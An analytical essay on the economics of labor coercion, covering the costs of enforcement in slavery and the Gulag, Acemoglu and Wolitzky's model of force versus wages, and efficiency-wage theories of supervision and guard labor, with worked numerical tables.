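# Enforcement costs and guard labor: how cheaper means of coercion change the incentive to coerce

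## What coercion costs and who is paid to enforce it

Coercion means using force or the threat of force to make someone work or obey on terms they would otherwise refuse, as in slavery, serfdom and prison labor. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011) that most labor was coerced for most of human history. Coercion always has an enforcement cost, which is what an employer, owner or ruler spends on watching, punishing and holding people, and on paying and controlling those who do that work. Economists and historians study this cost because it helps explain when people resort to force, and because new institutions and inventions, from the slave patrol to the vehicle tracker, have repeatedly lowered it.

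An employer who can force people to work has to provide only their upkeep, and a ruler who can force people to obey does not have to pay them to do so. The usual explanation for why employers and rulers don't use force everywhere is that force also costs money, often more than it saves. In *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith held that the work of free people "comes cheaper in the end than that performed by slaves", even in Boston and New York, where wages were very high. He attributed this to bad management of the slave's upkeep, which is handled by a "negligent master or careless overseer", while a free worker manages his own frugally.

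This is too strong as a general law, since West Indian sugar planters of the same period made very large profits from slave labor. *An Economic Analysis of Slavery* (Barzel 1977) argues instead that an owner gains from using slaves only if what remains after the costs of policing them exceeds what he would get by hiring free workers for the same task. Policing always uses up resources, and each further guard or inspection achieves less than the one before, so a sensible owner stops well short of preventing all shirking. On this view, slavery lasted only in the occupations where it met Barzel's condition.

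### The four parts of the bill

Monitoring means gathering information, by eye or by machine, on what a person does. An owner needs it to learn whether the work got done and whether the worker could have done more. The worker has good reason to hide both. Barzel cites a case, recorded by Frederick Law Olmsted on his travels in the slave South, in which nobody had found an affordable way to make an enslaved man earn as much as he could. The man was capable, and the estate's executor who had charge of him thought he ought to earn the estate $150 a year. One year's wages came to $18, and his medical care cost $45. Having tried everything else, the executor offered him his freedom for about $400. The man soon raised the money by overwork in a tobacco factory, with some help from a free brother.

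Punishment also reduces what the coercer gains, even where no law restrains it, because a worker who is hurt or starving produces less. Administrators of the Gulag, the Soviet system of forced-labor camps, cut the rations of prisoners who missed their quotas. The economic historian Gregory notes in *An Introduction to the Economics of the Gulag* that these prisoners then became too weak to work effectively. Courts in the American South faced a similar problem. They often ordered a severe whipping and sale out of the state for slaves they would otherwise have hanged, which preserved much of the slave's market value.

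Holding people in place also costs money. The more the Gulag's administrators moved prisoners between building sites, or hired them out to civilian enterprises, the harder it became to guard them. Putting factories and mines next to the camps eased the problem, but Gregory describes this as an expensive solution, and much of the work could not be done inside a camp. Holding people in remote labor colonies was cheaper because internal passport rules and the lack of transport helped keep them there.

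The rest of the money spent on coercion goes to enforcers, the people who watch, punish or hold others on behalf of an employer, owner or ruler. They want pay and have interests of their own. According to Gregory's *Who Is the Prisoner Here?*, the Soviet camps had 234,000 guards for 2.5 million prisoners when Stalin died in March 1953, roughly one to eleven. The Nazi camps had about one guard to thirteen inmates in 1945. Few people wanted to guard a Siberian camp for low pay, so the Soviet authorities coerced guards as well. In January 1939, more than a quarter of the armed guards were themselves prisoners. By early 1946, some 31,000 guards were people the authorities had forced into the job from postwar screening camps or whose papers they had confiscated.

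Guards recruited in this way were cheap but did the job badly. During 1948 about 22 percent of camp employees left or lost their jobs, almost 20,000 of them for breaches of discipline or crimes at work, and a fifth of the authorized posts were vacant. A 1951 report describes a guard who took two prisoners out drinking and handed one of them his automatic rifle; the prisoner shot him in the leg. In 1945 an official had proposed making the guards part of the interior ministry's special forces, but his superiors rejected the idea, partly because of the expense. In the later years camp managers could keep order only by leaving discipline to gangs of prisoners. Gregory counts this loss of control among the reasons the Soviet leadership began to dismantle the camps in 1953. The ratio of guards to prisoners therefore understates what control would have cost, because it counts unreliable guards the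 same as effective ones.

### Who carries it

An employer may pay for coercion himself. Acemoglu and Wolitzky list weapons, guards to prevent escapes, the seizure of workers' identity documents, political connections, and a court system that favors his side. But employers often share the cost by using the police and judges, as landowners in the American South did before and after the Civil War. Some of the laws these landowners obtained make sense only as a way of protecting one another. Large communities of free Black people would have made it easier for slaves to escape and hide, so an owner who freed a slave made holding slaves more expensive for his neighbors. Barzel therefore finds it unsurprising that public opinion, and often state law, discouraged owners from freeing slaves or letting them buy their freedom.

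Elsewhere private strongmen do the enforcing. In Bangladesh the government grants fishing rights in inland waters to cooperatives of fishermen, few of whom can keep others out. The fishermen commonly sell the rights to moneylenders and fish merchants with political connections. These "waterlords" have clients who watch the water for them, and they seize intruders' gear or threaten worse, with little to fear from the law. Bowles and Jayadev (2004) stress in *Guard Labor* that the waterlords fish no better than the people who sold to them, and end up with the rights because they are better at enforcing them.

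Neighbors who have to serve are the cheapest enforcers for whoever gives the orders. Slave patrols in the American South drew on white men who were legally required to serve. A landlord can get similar help without a law if he can induce other villagers to shun a tenant who rejects his terms, an arrangement that several economists have modeled. In the Gulag, almost 140,000 inmates served as informers, and half of them were assigned to report planned escapes. Over the long run, such work has passed from communities to specialists. Bowles and Jayadev call these specialists guard labor, meaning labor that upholds claims and property instead of producing, though their count includes prisoners and the unemployed along with supervisors, guards and soldiers. Payroll figures omit most of what neighbors and informers do, so a country with few paid guards may still use a great deal of people's time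 for enforcement.

### Taking the job and working hard in it

A person's outside option is what he or she would get by refusing a job or leaving it. An employer can make a bad job acceptable by improving the job or by worsening the worker's outside option. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's formal model is based on employers who do the second. They treat this as the essence of coercion because it makes people accept terms they would otherwise have turned down.

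Making someone accept a job does not make them work hard at it. Employers of free workers rely heavily on the employment rent to get effort. This rent is the amount by which the job is better for the worker than their next best option. If a job is worth 10 a day to a worker whose next best option is worth 7, the rent is 3, and the worker will put up with a good deal to avoid losing it. Bowles and Jayadev attribute the employer's power over the worker to the worker's vulnerability to this loss. A slaveholder cannot threaten a slave with dismissal, because dismissing the slave would mean freeing them.

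A coercer must get effort through punishment or reward, and many ended up offering rewards. Gulag officials concluded that coercion alone was not sufficient and introduced material incentives, which they came to distribute among prisoners much as civilian enterprises did among their workers. They also shortened sentences for exemplary work, which was one of their most effective incentives but meant losing their best workers early. Some American slaveholders let slaves who paid them an annual fee find their own work and support themselves, which spared the owners most of the supervision.

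The task also affects how far force can replace reward. In *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, Fenoaltea (1984) separates work that needs mainly effort from work that needs mainly care. Pain can make a person dig faster, but it is much less effective at making anyone careful. Galley owners who needed skilled oarsmen sometimes used free crews.

Running away and slacking are both acts that a coercer wants to deter. The standard way to think about deterrence goes back to the economist Becker, whose essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974) treats offenders as people who weigh gains against expected penalties. Let b be the gain from a forbidden act, p the probability that someone detects and punishes it, and f the severity of the punishment, measured in the same units as the gain. In its simplest form the condition is that the threat deters the act if

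p × f > b.

If slacking for a day is worth 3 to a worker and the overseer catches one slacker in ten, the punishment must be worse than a loss of 30 to deter slacking. If he catches half of them, it need only be worse than a loss of 6. A coercer can get the same obedience with more watching or with harsher punishment. This calculation assumes that people know the odds and care only about the average result, which may not be true of frightened or desperate people.

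The same condition shows why a coercer who gives workers less must spend more to keep them from leaving. A worker kept on 4 a day who could earn 10 elsewhere gains 6 for every day he stays free, so the expected punishment for running away has to outweigh the total gain. A free worker who earns an employment rent would lose it by leaving, so his employer doesn't need guards to keep him.

### A worked example

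In a hypothetical example, a free worker costs 10 a day and produces one unit of output. A coerced worker costs 4 in food and another 2 in escapes and damage, produces 80 percent as much, and needs a share of a guard who is paid 15.

| | Wage or food | Escapes and damage | Share of guard | Output | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free worker | 10 | – | – | 1.0 | 10.00 |
| Coerced, one guard per 5 workers | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.8 | 11.25 |
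| Coerced, one guard per 15 workers | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 8.75 |

Coercion is more expensive than paying wages with one guard for every five workers, but cheaper with one for every fifteen, even when the food, escapes, output and guard's pay stay the same. The two cost the same at one guard for every seven and a half workers. If a tower, fence or camera let each guard oversee more people than that, an employer who cared only about cost would switch from wages to coercion if the law let him.

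The result also depends on the other entries. If coerced workers produced as much as free ones, coercion would be more profitable than hiring free workers even with one guard for every four workers. Coerced workers may produce that much. The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman estimated that slave farms in the American South were 28 percent more efficient than free southern farms. Other scholars dispute the figure, and Barzel attributes it to owners driving slaves at a pace no free worker would accept. If free workers cost 8 instead of 10, the employer with one guard for every fifteen workers would go back to paying wages.

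The choice to coerce also depends on who pays the guards. Suppose that guarding stays at its expensive level of one to five, but the state pays for the guards out of taxes. The employer now chooses force because his own cost falls to 7.50 per unit, even though the technology has not improved and the full cost, including the taxpayers' share, is still 11.25.

### Two effects of cheaper enforcement

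In the example, a better guard ratio makes an employer switch from wages to force. An employer who already uses force, with one guard for every ten workers and a cost of about 9.40 per unit, would also save money with one guard for every fifteen. The calculation doesn't show what he would do next. He might keep the savings and change nothing for his workers, or he might cut their food, now that running away is harder, or lengthen their workday. Whether cheaper enforcement leads more people to use force is therefore a separate question from whether it leads those who already use it to treat their workers more harshly.

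In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, cheaper threats against workers usually make employers both more likely to coerce and more coercive when they do. The exception is a fall in a fixed cost, one that stays the same however hard an employer coerces, such as the price of acquiring a captive or the risk of breaking a legal ban. If prices and outside options don't change, a lower fixed cost leads more employers to coerce but gives those already doing so no reason to change what they do.

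Historical evidence seldom covers both how many people were coerced and how harshly they were treated. The number of slaves or forced laborers in a region is weak evidence of how their owners treated them. Records of punishment can also mislead, because an overseer who catches more offenders can deter them with lighter penalties, so floggings may become less frequent as control tightens. Rations, hours and what workers had left to live on are better evidence of how hard an employer pressed them.

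## A model of the choice between wages and force

The hypothetical employer with guards chose between two fixed prices, one for a free worker and one for a coerced worker. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the employer also decides how much force to acquire, and that decision changes what he pays and how much work he asks for.

### The employer's problem

An employer has already met a worker. If her work succeeds, it yields output x, which he sells at price P; if it fails, it yields nothing. He first chooses a quantity of guns, g, which stands for any means of harming a worker who refuses him. Guns cost him ηχ(g), where χ is convex, so each additional unit costs more than the last. The cost of guns, η, scales the total and depends on law, institutions and technology.

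He also offers a contract, which pays a wage w if the work succeeds and imposes a punishment z if it fails. Neither can be negative, because the worker has no money to give him. If she refuses, she suffers the harm g and then gets her outside option ū, for a total of ū − g. If she accepts, she chooses her effort a, which is the probability that the work succeeds and which lowers her utility by c(a). The employer sees whether the work succeeded but not how hard she tried.

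The contract has to meet two conditions. She must prefer accepting it to refusing, which is the participation constraint:

a·w − (1 − a)·z − c(a) ≥ ū − g.

The left side is her average wage minus her average punishment and the cost of her effort. Guns appear only on the right side. In equilibrium she accepts and the employer never uses the guns on her, but he still has to buy them because the threat wouldn't be credible without them.

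The other condition is the incentive constraint, which says that the effort he wants must be the effort she would choose:

w + z = c′(a).

Here c′(a) is the extra disutility to her of slightly raising her chance of success, and w + z is how much better off she is if she succeeds than if she fails. She raises her effort until the two are equal.

Suppose the employer adds one unit of guns and wants the same effort as before. Refusing now leaves the worker one unit worse off, so he can make the contract one unit worse too. He has to keep the gap between success and failure unchanged, so he cuts the wage by one and raises the punishment by one. The lower wage saves him money only when the work succeeds, which happens with probability a. The harsher punishment brings him nothing. A unit of guns is therefore worth a to him, and he buys guns until the next unit costs that much:

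χ′(g) = a/η.

Effort and coercion reinforce each other in the model. An employer who gets more effort pays the success wage more often, so he gains more from guns that reduce that wage. Once guns have reduced it, he makes more profit from each success, so he wants more effort.

### What happens when force gets cheaper

A numerical example shows the size of these effects. Let the cost of effort be c(a) = −ln(1 − a), which is small for low effort and grows without limit as success becomes certain. Let χ(g) = g²/2, let a success be worth Px = 3, and let the outside option be 0. The rule for guns is then simply g = a/η. Putting both constraints into the employer's profit gives

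2a + a·ln(1 − a) + a·g − η·g²/2,

and he picks the a and g that make this as large as possible.

| | No guns | η = 2 | η = 1 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns (g) | 0 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 1.38 |
| Effort (a) | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Wage after success | 1.79 | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.79 |
| Punishment after failure | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.30 | 2.42 |
| Employer's profit | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 1.05 |
| Worker's welfare | 0 | −0.29 | −0.62 | −1.38 |
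| Profit plus welfare | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.21 | −0.33 |

Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that guns and effort rise whenever η falls, for any cost functions of the general shape they assume. The worker's welfare falls because the employer never gives her more than the minimum she will accept, ū − g, so each unit he adds to the threat, g, lowers her welfare by one unit.

Once force is cheap enough, with η below about 0.61 in the example, the employer also demands more than the efficient level of effort. That level is 0.67, where the burden on the worker of a little more effort equals what it adds to output. An employer without guns asks for less than this because he has to pay for effort. The worker has no money to hand over, so an employer with a strong enough threat takes extra work from her instead.

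The sum in the bottom row of the table falls because the worker loses all of g, while the employer gains only a·g and has to pay for the guns out of that. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that the sum is always lower with coercion than without it. The loss may not show up in output. At η = 1, output less the cost of effort is 0.89, slightly more than the 0.85 without guns, but the worker suffers punishment worth 0.49 on average and the employer spends 0.19 on guns. The high productivity that Fogel and Engerman reported for slave farms in the American South is therefore compatible with a system whose losses exceed its gains.

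In the example, spending on force rises from 0.09 to 0.47 as its price, η, falls from 2 to 0.5. A historian who finds that an estate spent more on guards therefore cannot infer that guarding had become more expensive.

Pay is an equally poor guide to how well off a coerced worker is. With η at 1, raising the value of a success from 3 to 4 increases the wage after success from 1.35 to 1.53 but lowers the worker's welfare from −0.62 to −0.71. Her effort is worth more, so the employer threatens her more and works her harder. A coerced worker is therefore better off with a less productive employer. In the model, trade in slaves makes them worse off even if it enslaves nobody new, because it moves them to the employers who can get the most out of them. In a numerical example from Acemoglu and Wolitzky's 2009 working paper, moving a worker from an employer with productivity 3.1 to one with 3.2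 lowers the combined welfare of worker and employer from about 0.99 to 0.98.

A better outside option has the opposite effect. Raising ū from 0 to 0.5 in the example, again with η at 1, increases the worker's welfare by 0.57. Her welfare rises by 0.07 more than ū itself because she is more expensive to employ, so the employer asks for less effort and buys fewer guns.

### Other employers' guns

A worker who runs away may end up with another employer who uses force. Let γ be the chance of this, ũ what she would get in free employment, and G the average quantity of guns that employers hold. Running away is then worth

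ū = ũ − [γ/(1 − γ)]·G.

The more other employers coerce, the less the worker can gain by escaping from her own. In the example with η = 1 and ũ = 0, suppose half of all runaways end up with another coercive employer. If the price of output doesn't change, each employer's guns rise only from 0.62 to 0.69, but the worker's welfare falls from −0.62 to −1.38. That is as bad for her as halving the cost of guns would be if only her employer used them. Coercion by the others also raises each employer's profit from 0.83 to 1.29.

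The price of output would probably change, however. Coerced workers produce more, and if buyers take the extra output only at a lower price, employers lose part of what they gained. The working paper shows that when the price falls steeply enough, employers and workers alike would be better off under a ban on coercion. No employer has a reason to stop alone, because his output is too small to affect the price. The economist Evsey Domar raised a different question, whether scarce labor encourages coercion. In the same model, it does if scarcity raises the price of output by more than it raises workers' outside options.

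### Cheaper force and better measurement

A watchtower can make it easier for an employer to catch people who leave, which lowers η. It can also show him who is working hard, which solves the problem of hidden effort but leaves η unchanged. These two uses have different effects, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky include a benchmark that separates them.

In the benchmark the employer can simply dictate effort. He chooses the efficient level, 0.67 in the example, and needs no gap between reward and punishment to obtain it. A unit of guns now saves him a full unit of pay, where before it saved him a unit only when the work succeeded. His rule for guns becomes

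χ′(g) = 1/η.

At η = 1 his guns rise from 0.62 to 1, although force costs exactly what it did before.

| η = 1 | Effort hidden, no guns | Effort hidden, guns | Effort dictated, no guns | Effort dictated, guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 0 | 0.62 | 0 | 1 |
| Effort | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Average pay | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| Employer's profit | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| Worker's welfare | 0 | −0.62 | 0 | −1 |
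| Profit plus welfare | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Once the employer can see and dictate the coerced worker's effort, she does as she is told and is no longer punished. She is still worse off, because she avoids punishment worth 0.49 on average but loses 0.74 in pay and works somewhat harder.

Better measurement of effort can also lead an employer to switch from wages to force. Guns add 0.17 to his profit when effort is hidden and 0.50 when he can dictate it. Suppose that coercing anyone also reduces his payoff by a fixed 0.3, for example because he risks prosecution. He would then pay wages if he could not see effort and use force if he could dictate it.

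Some of the earlier results depend on effort being hard to observe, and they disappear in the benchmark. The employer's choice of guns no longer depends on the price of output or on the worker's outside option, so a better outside option helps her directly but doesn't also reduce coercion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky defend the assumption that effort is hard to observe as realistic, partly on the ground that many coercive employers did punish people, which they wouldn't have needed to do if they could see everything.

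Close monitoring goes with low pay in free employment too. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Employment and Community*, distinguish tough jobs, with intensive monitoring and small employment rents, from soft jobs, with less monitoring, larger rents and an exchange of favors between managers and workers. Managers may keep jobs soft to avoid losing the benefits of belonging to a community, so the choice between tough and soft jobs depends on more than the price of monitoring.

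### How much depends on the assumptions

The comparison with "no guns" understates the case for free labor, because even without guns the employer in the model can punish failure, and he uses this to hold the worker down to her outside option. If he could neither threaten nor punish her in the example, he would have to offer 1.73 for success and settle for effort of 0.42. The worker would keep an employment rent of 0.18, and the sum of profit and welfare would be 0.72 instead of 0.66. Guns would also be useless to him then. He would be paying the rent to get her to work rather than to keep her from leaving, so making her outside option worse would not let him pay her less.

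The basic version assumes that punishment costs the employer nothing, but most real punishments cost him something. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that η has the same effects when punishment is costly, provided that each further unit costs no more than the one before. That condition is doubtful for hunger: a small cut in rations may reduce an employer's output only slightly, while the Gulag's cuts left prisoners too weak to work effectively. Where the cost of punishing rises steeply, more guns may allow threats that are too costly to carry out, and effort and coercion no longer necessarily rise together.

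Acemoglu and Wolitzky also consider a worker who can run away after failing but before being punished. The employer then needs guns to punish her at all, so force could help make contracts enforceable. They find that coercion still lowers total welfare in this version, as long as guns do no more harm to someone who leaves late than to someone who leaves at once. Cheaper guns may leave effort and coercion unchanged, but never reduce them. In an earlier model of slavery by Chwe, where the master can punish but cannot worsen the worker's outside option, coercion typically raises efficiency. The disagreement depends on what force is used for, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky's conclusion follows if it is mainly used to make people accept terms they would have refused.

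The model assumes that worker and employer are both risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average results. If the worker disliked risk, the employer would have a further reason to use force to hold down the wage, because she would need ever larger increases in pay to be equally willing to work harder. According to the paper, this argument is not completely general.

A more restrictive assumption is that employers do not compete for workers. If workers could choose among employers beforehand, an employer known to have guns would have to compensate them for that risk to attract anyone. The assumption fits captured slaves and serfs tied to the land. It also fits many modern cases in which a recruiter promises good conditions and the employer then stops workers from leaving the plantation or mine.

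Finally, each employer in the model buys his own guns, although in practice courts and police supply much of the force. In the working paper, Acemoglu and Wolitzky extend their main results to employers who exercise force jointly, but they do not model how those employers agree to share the cost or persuade a government to pass the laws they want. The model therefore shows what an employer does once η has fallen, but not why a legislature would lower it.

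### Work in which pay beats force

The model assumes that the employer can find out at no expense whether the work succeeded, and that he knows how burdensome effort is to the worker. Barzel starts from the expense of getting such information. Monitoring effort requires constant supervision. An employer can wait to check output until the job is done, but must then check its quality as well.

He takes an example from Olmsted's visit to a rice estate, where women were burning a field to kill weed seeds. They usually worked by the task, each with a set patch to burn in a day. After heavy rain had made some patches harder to burn than others, the owner put them to work by the day under a driver. The owner said they then covered no more than a quarter of the usual ground, and he thought them lazy. The wet ground must explain part of the difference, so the case illustrates the problem but can't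 be used to estimate its size.

An owner could measure how much a slave produced, but not how much the slave was capable of producing. If owners had based each slave's task on past output, those who worked quickly would have been given more work, so slaves would have hidden their ability. Barzel argues that this is why owners set uniform quotas. Under these quotas, the ablest slaves sometimes finished by two in the afternoon, while weaker ones could exhaust themselves trying to keep up. He thinks even an owner who cared only about money might therefore work a valuable slave to death.

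Paying slaves could be cheaper than watching them, and Barzel treats such payments as another way of policing them. His best evidence that force often failed to extract everything a person could produce comes from slaves who bought their own freedom. If policing cost nothing, a slave's price would equal everything an owner could extract from him over his lifetime, and he would need his whole working life to pay it. Some skilled slaves bought their freedom within ten years, so they must have produced far more when working for themselves than their owners could extract by force. But few slaves in the United States ever bought their freedom, so this evidence comes from an unusual group.

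Owners who let slaves find their own work for an annual fee had even less to measure, since they only needed to check that the money had arrived. In the benchmark, better measurement makes force more attractive because the employer can observe effort itself and order as much of it as he likes. An owner who collects a fee sees only a result, and gets it by leaving the worker alone. Better measurement can therefore favor pay when it makes results, rather than effort, easier to observe.

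The other limit on force is that pain gets people to work hard more readily than it gets them to work carefully. Fenoaltea explains this with psychological research suggesting that fear and anger raise arousal, which helps with physical tasks but not mental ones. He cites one estimate that no more than a quarter of soldiers under attack manage to fire their rifles.

His historical examples mostly fit. In the silver mines of colonial Potosí, forced laborers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the seam were free. In the Chocó region of Colombia, many enslaved miners gained their freedom. Their case fits even though they were miners, because they extracted precious metal from loose deposits, where the work needed more care than strength.

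Fenoaltea also compares how much damage a careless or resentful worker could do. In the American South in 1860, the buildings, animals, equipment and other property that a slave might ruin were worth about $200 per slave, a quarter of the average slave's price. In a Roman vineyard, the planted vines alone were worth about five times the price of the slave who tended them. Even if each vineyard slave had four dependents, the vines were worth about one slave's price per person. Vineyard owners therefore risked greater damage if they used pain to make slaves work.

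Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain the same pattern differently. In their model, employers use more coercion on workers who are more valuable to them, so a coerced worker has a reason not to learn skills that are useful only to her employer, and even to sabotage his equipment. She has a strong reason to learn skills that would help her more elsewhere, because a better outside option reduces coercion. In their view, force fails in skilled work because coerced people avoid acquiring the skill, whereas Fenoaltea thinks it fails because frightened people use the skill badly. The Potosí miners fit either explanation.

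On both accounts, cheaper force should spread coercion first in work that needs effort and little else. The turpentine farms of the American South are consistent with this. Fenoaltea describes them as the last places in the South, apart from prison gangs, to use pain to drive workers, and they kept doing so after the formal abolition of slavery.

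## Supervisors as a substitute for higher pay, and counts of guard labor

For free workers, the threat of dismissal takes the place of physical punishment, because a dismissed worker loses an employment rent. An employer who watches workers more closely can pay a smaller rent.

### How large the rent has to be

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, start from the fact that observing effort costs employers money. Let e be the amount of money that would just compensate a worker for the effort of a year's honest work. If she slacks, her employer catches and dismisses her at a rate of q a year, which takes two years on average when q = 0.5 and six months when q = 2. Jobs also end for reasons unrelated to slacking, such as a closure, at a rate of b a year. (In Becker's condition, b was the gain from an offense.) She discounts future income at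 a yearly rate of r.

Slacking for a short time saves her some effort but puts the job at risk. She will work only if

q × (value of having the job − value of being unemployed) ≥ e.

This has the same form as Becker's condition, with the lost job as the punishment. The job must be worth at least e/q more to her than unemployment. That is a lump sum, and the employer provides it through her pay, year by year. Since she discounts the future and may lose the job anyway, the yearly rent that adds up to e/q is

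(r + b)e/q.

Suppose e is $2,000 and r + b is 0.3, for example because the discount rate is 5 percent and one job in four ends each year. With q = 0.5, the job must be worth $4,000 more than unemployment, and the rent is $1,200 a year. With q = 2, these figures fall to $1,000 and $300. The worker works equally hard in both cases and nobody loses a job for slacking, but the employer who detects slacking four times as fast pays a quarter of the rent.

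The value of being unemployed depends in turn on how soon she would find other work. If unemployed people find jobs at a rate of x a year and have an income of z in the meantime, the lowest wage that prevents slacking is

z + e + (r + b + x)e/q.

If finding a job takes six months on average, x is 2, and the last term is 9.2 with slow detection and 2.3 with fast detection. As the wait for a new job shrinks toward zero, x grows without limit and no wage is high enough to keep discipline. Shapiro and Stiglitz conclude that imperfect monitoring makes some unemployment unavoidable. Better monitoring lets employers keep discipline with less unemployment.

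A slaveholder could make punishment more severe without paying the slave anything, but an employer of free workers can make dismissal a harsher punishment only by improving the job, unless someone else makes unemployment worse. He would not have to make the job better than workers' alternatives if each new worker put down a large deposit and lost it when caught slacking, but few workers have that much money.

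### Paying more or watching more

Shapiro and Stiglitz take the detection rate as given, although employers can raise it by hiring supervisors. In *The labor market and corporate structure*, Acemoglu and Newman (2002) let the employer choose it. In the simplest version of their model, q is now the probability that the employer catches a worker who slacks, and she gets nothing if caught. She works if the wage is at least e/q. More supervisors per worker raise q, but each one adds less than the one before. The employer chooses the cheapest combination of wage and supervision that keeps people working.

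In a hypothetical example, effort costs the worker 5, a supervisor earns 20, and m supervisors per worker catch a slacker with probability m/(m + 0.04).

| Workers per supervisor | Chance of catching a slacker | Wage | Supervision per worker | Employer's cost | Worker's rent | Effort plus supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 6 | 4.00 | 10.00 | 1 | 9.00 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 7 | 2.00 | 9.00 | 2 | 7.00 |
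| 15 | 0.63 | 8 | 1.33 | 9.33 | 3 | 6.33 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 9 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 4 | 6.00 |

An employer minimizing his own costs chooses one supervisor for every ten workers. Moving to fifteen workers per supervisor would save him 0.67 in supervision, but he would have to raise the wage by 1. The last column includes only what production uses up, which is the workers' effort and the supervisors' time, and it keeps falling as each supervisor oversees more workers.

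Bowles and Jayadev describe this as too much stick and not enough carrot. Paying a larger rent only transfers money from the employer to the worker, whereas a supervisor could be producing something instead. Acemoglu and Newman agree and call monitoring a kind of rent-seeking, because the employer spends resources to get a larger share of the output. They prove that an unregulated market never maximizes net output in their model. A tax on profits that paid for a wage subsidy would increase net output, provided that workers caught slacking did not receive the subsidy.

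Such a policy would leave the owners worse off. Acemoglu and Newman show that nobody could make the workers better off without hurting the owners, so the case for less supervision rests on total output or on a preference for the workers. Higher wages also reduce hiring, and the table does not account for this effect. Acemoglu and Newman include it and find that, over some range, a wage floor raises net output or lowers it only slightly, even though fewer people have jobs.

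Their other main result is that higher wages go with less monitoring, whether a union, a law or competition among employers raised them. An employer who has to pay well anyway can rely on the threat of losing that wage to discourage slacking, so he needs fewer supervisors. Laws that stop employers from dismissing people who slack are an exception, because they remove that threat.

When employers compete for scarce workers, new jobs are easy to find, so workers fear dismissal less and employers have a reason to watch them more closely. Acemoglu and Newman find that higher pay and the higher salaries supervisors can then demand outweigh this effect, so employers monitor less. This result requires either that employers can withhold some pay from workers they catch shirking or that supervisors' salaries rise with other wages. If neither holds, employers respond to a tighter labor market only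 by raising wages, and they monitor as much as before.

Acemoglu and Newman think the trade-off between supervision and pay could help explain why the number of managers per worker rose fast in the United States and Canada between the 1970s and the 1990s, but slowly or not at all in Italy, Spain, Japan and Norway. Over roughly the same period, the wages of unskilled and production workers in the United States fell by as much as 30 percent. On this reading, American firms hired more supervisors because lower wages gave workers less to lose if they were fired. They warn that countries define managers differently, and a rise in managers that coincides with a fall in wages does not test this explanation.

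Direct tests have had mixed results. Groshen and Krueger (1990), in *The Structure of Supervision and Pay in Hospitals*, used data on 300 American hospitals in 1985. Staff nurses earned less where there were more supervisors, but the other occupations showed no such pattern. *Carrots and Sticks* compared 200 firms in one sector of one state in 1982 and reported little evidence of a trade-off between supervision and pay.

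Comparisons across firms can hide a trade-off between supervision and pay. A firm whose work is hard to observe may need both more supervisors and higher pay than other firms, so the two rise together across firms even if each firm could substitute one for the other. A wage increase imposed from outside the firm avoids much of this problem. In *Efficiency Wages and the Economic Effects of the Minimum Wage*, Georgiadis studied residential care homes, where the introduction of the British minimum wage in 1999 forced up pay, and found support for the trade-off.

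### Who pays to protect property

Bowles and Jayadev put the same choice between wages and monitoring into a model of a whole economy, in which the owners also need protection against theft. The worker decides how much effort, e, to make. (In this model e is the effort itself and not its cost.) Her chance of dismissal, t, falls with effort and rises with monitoring, m. If v is the value to her of keeping the job and z the value of losing it, she works up to the point where

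u_e = t_e × (v − z).

Here u_e is the effect of slightly more effort on her present well-being, and t_e is its effect on her chance of dismissal. Both are negative. Suppose the job is worth 40 more to her than unemployment, and one more unit of effort lowers her chance of dismissal by five percentage points. The extra effort is then worth 2 to her, so she makes it if it reduces her present well-being by less than 2. Closer monitoring gets more effort from her by making t_e more negative. A higher wage also increases her effort, by raising v, as do worse prospects for the unemployed, by lowering z.

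The employer pays a wage w and spends m on monitoring for each hour of labor he hires. His best combination satisfies

e_w = e_m = e/(w + m).

The last dollar the employer spends on wages must bring as much extra effort as the last dollar he spends on monitoring. Otherwise he could gain by moving money from one to the other. Both must also equal the average effort he gets per dollar. If spending another dollar per hour of labor brought more effort than that average, he would do better to spend more on each hour and hire fewer hours.

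The government taxes profits at a rate τ and spends the money on police, prisons and defense. Owners reinvest all their after-tax profits, but each year they lose a share δ of their wealth to theft and confiscation. Their wealth then grows at the rate

(1 − τ)π(h) − δ(h, τ),

where π is the profit rate and h the level of employment. Bowles and Jayadev ask what tax and what level of employment the owners would choose if they could act together, or if the state acted for them. They would accept a higher tax as long as it saved more property than it cost. At a profit rate of 10 percent, one more percentage point of tax costs them 0.1 percent of their wealth a year, so it pays if it cuts their yearly losses by more than that.

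Owners would not want full employment, because workers would no longer fear dismissal and owners would have to pay them more for the same effort. But unemployment increases theft, so owners would choose somewhat more employment than the level that maximizes pre-tax profits. Their best policy therefore leaves some people unemployed and others in prison, which is why Bowles and Jayadev count both groups as guard labor.

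The model describes what owners would want if they acted together. It provides no evidence that governments set taxes and interest rates to suit them, and voters also influence both. The argument for counting the unemployed as guard labor depends largely on this part of the model, while the argument for counting supervisors and police does not.

### The American count

For the United States, Bowles and Jayadev count supervisors, private guards, police, court and prison staff, soldiers, civilian defense employees and workers who make military equipment. They also count prisoners and the unemployed, including an estimate for people who have given up looking for work. They measure at the peaks of the business cycle so that recessions do not distort the trend. The figures below are percentages of the labor force, and the bottom row is the total minus supervisors and the unemployed.

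| | 1890 | 1929 | 1948 | 1966 | 1979 | 1989 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All guard labor | 6.0 | 6.9 | 18.9 | 20.9 | 23.4 | 24.9 | 26.1 |
| Supervisors | 0.8 | 1.4 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 11.7 | 13.2 | 15.7 |
| Unemployed | 4.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
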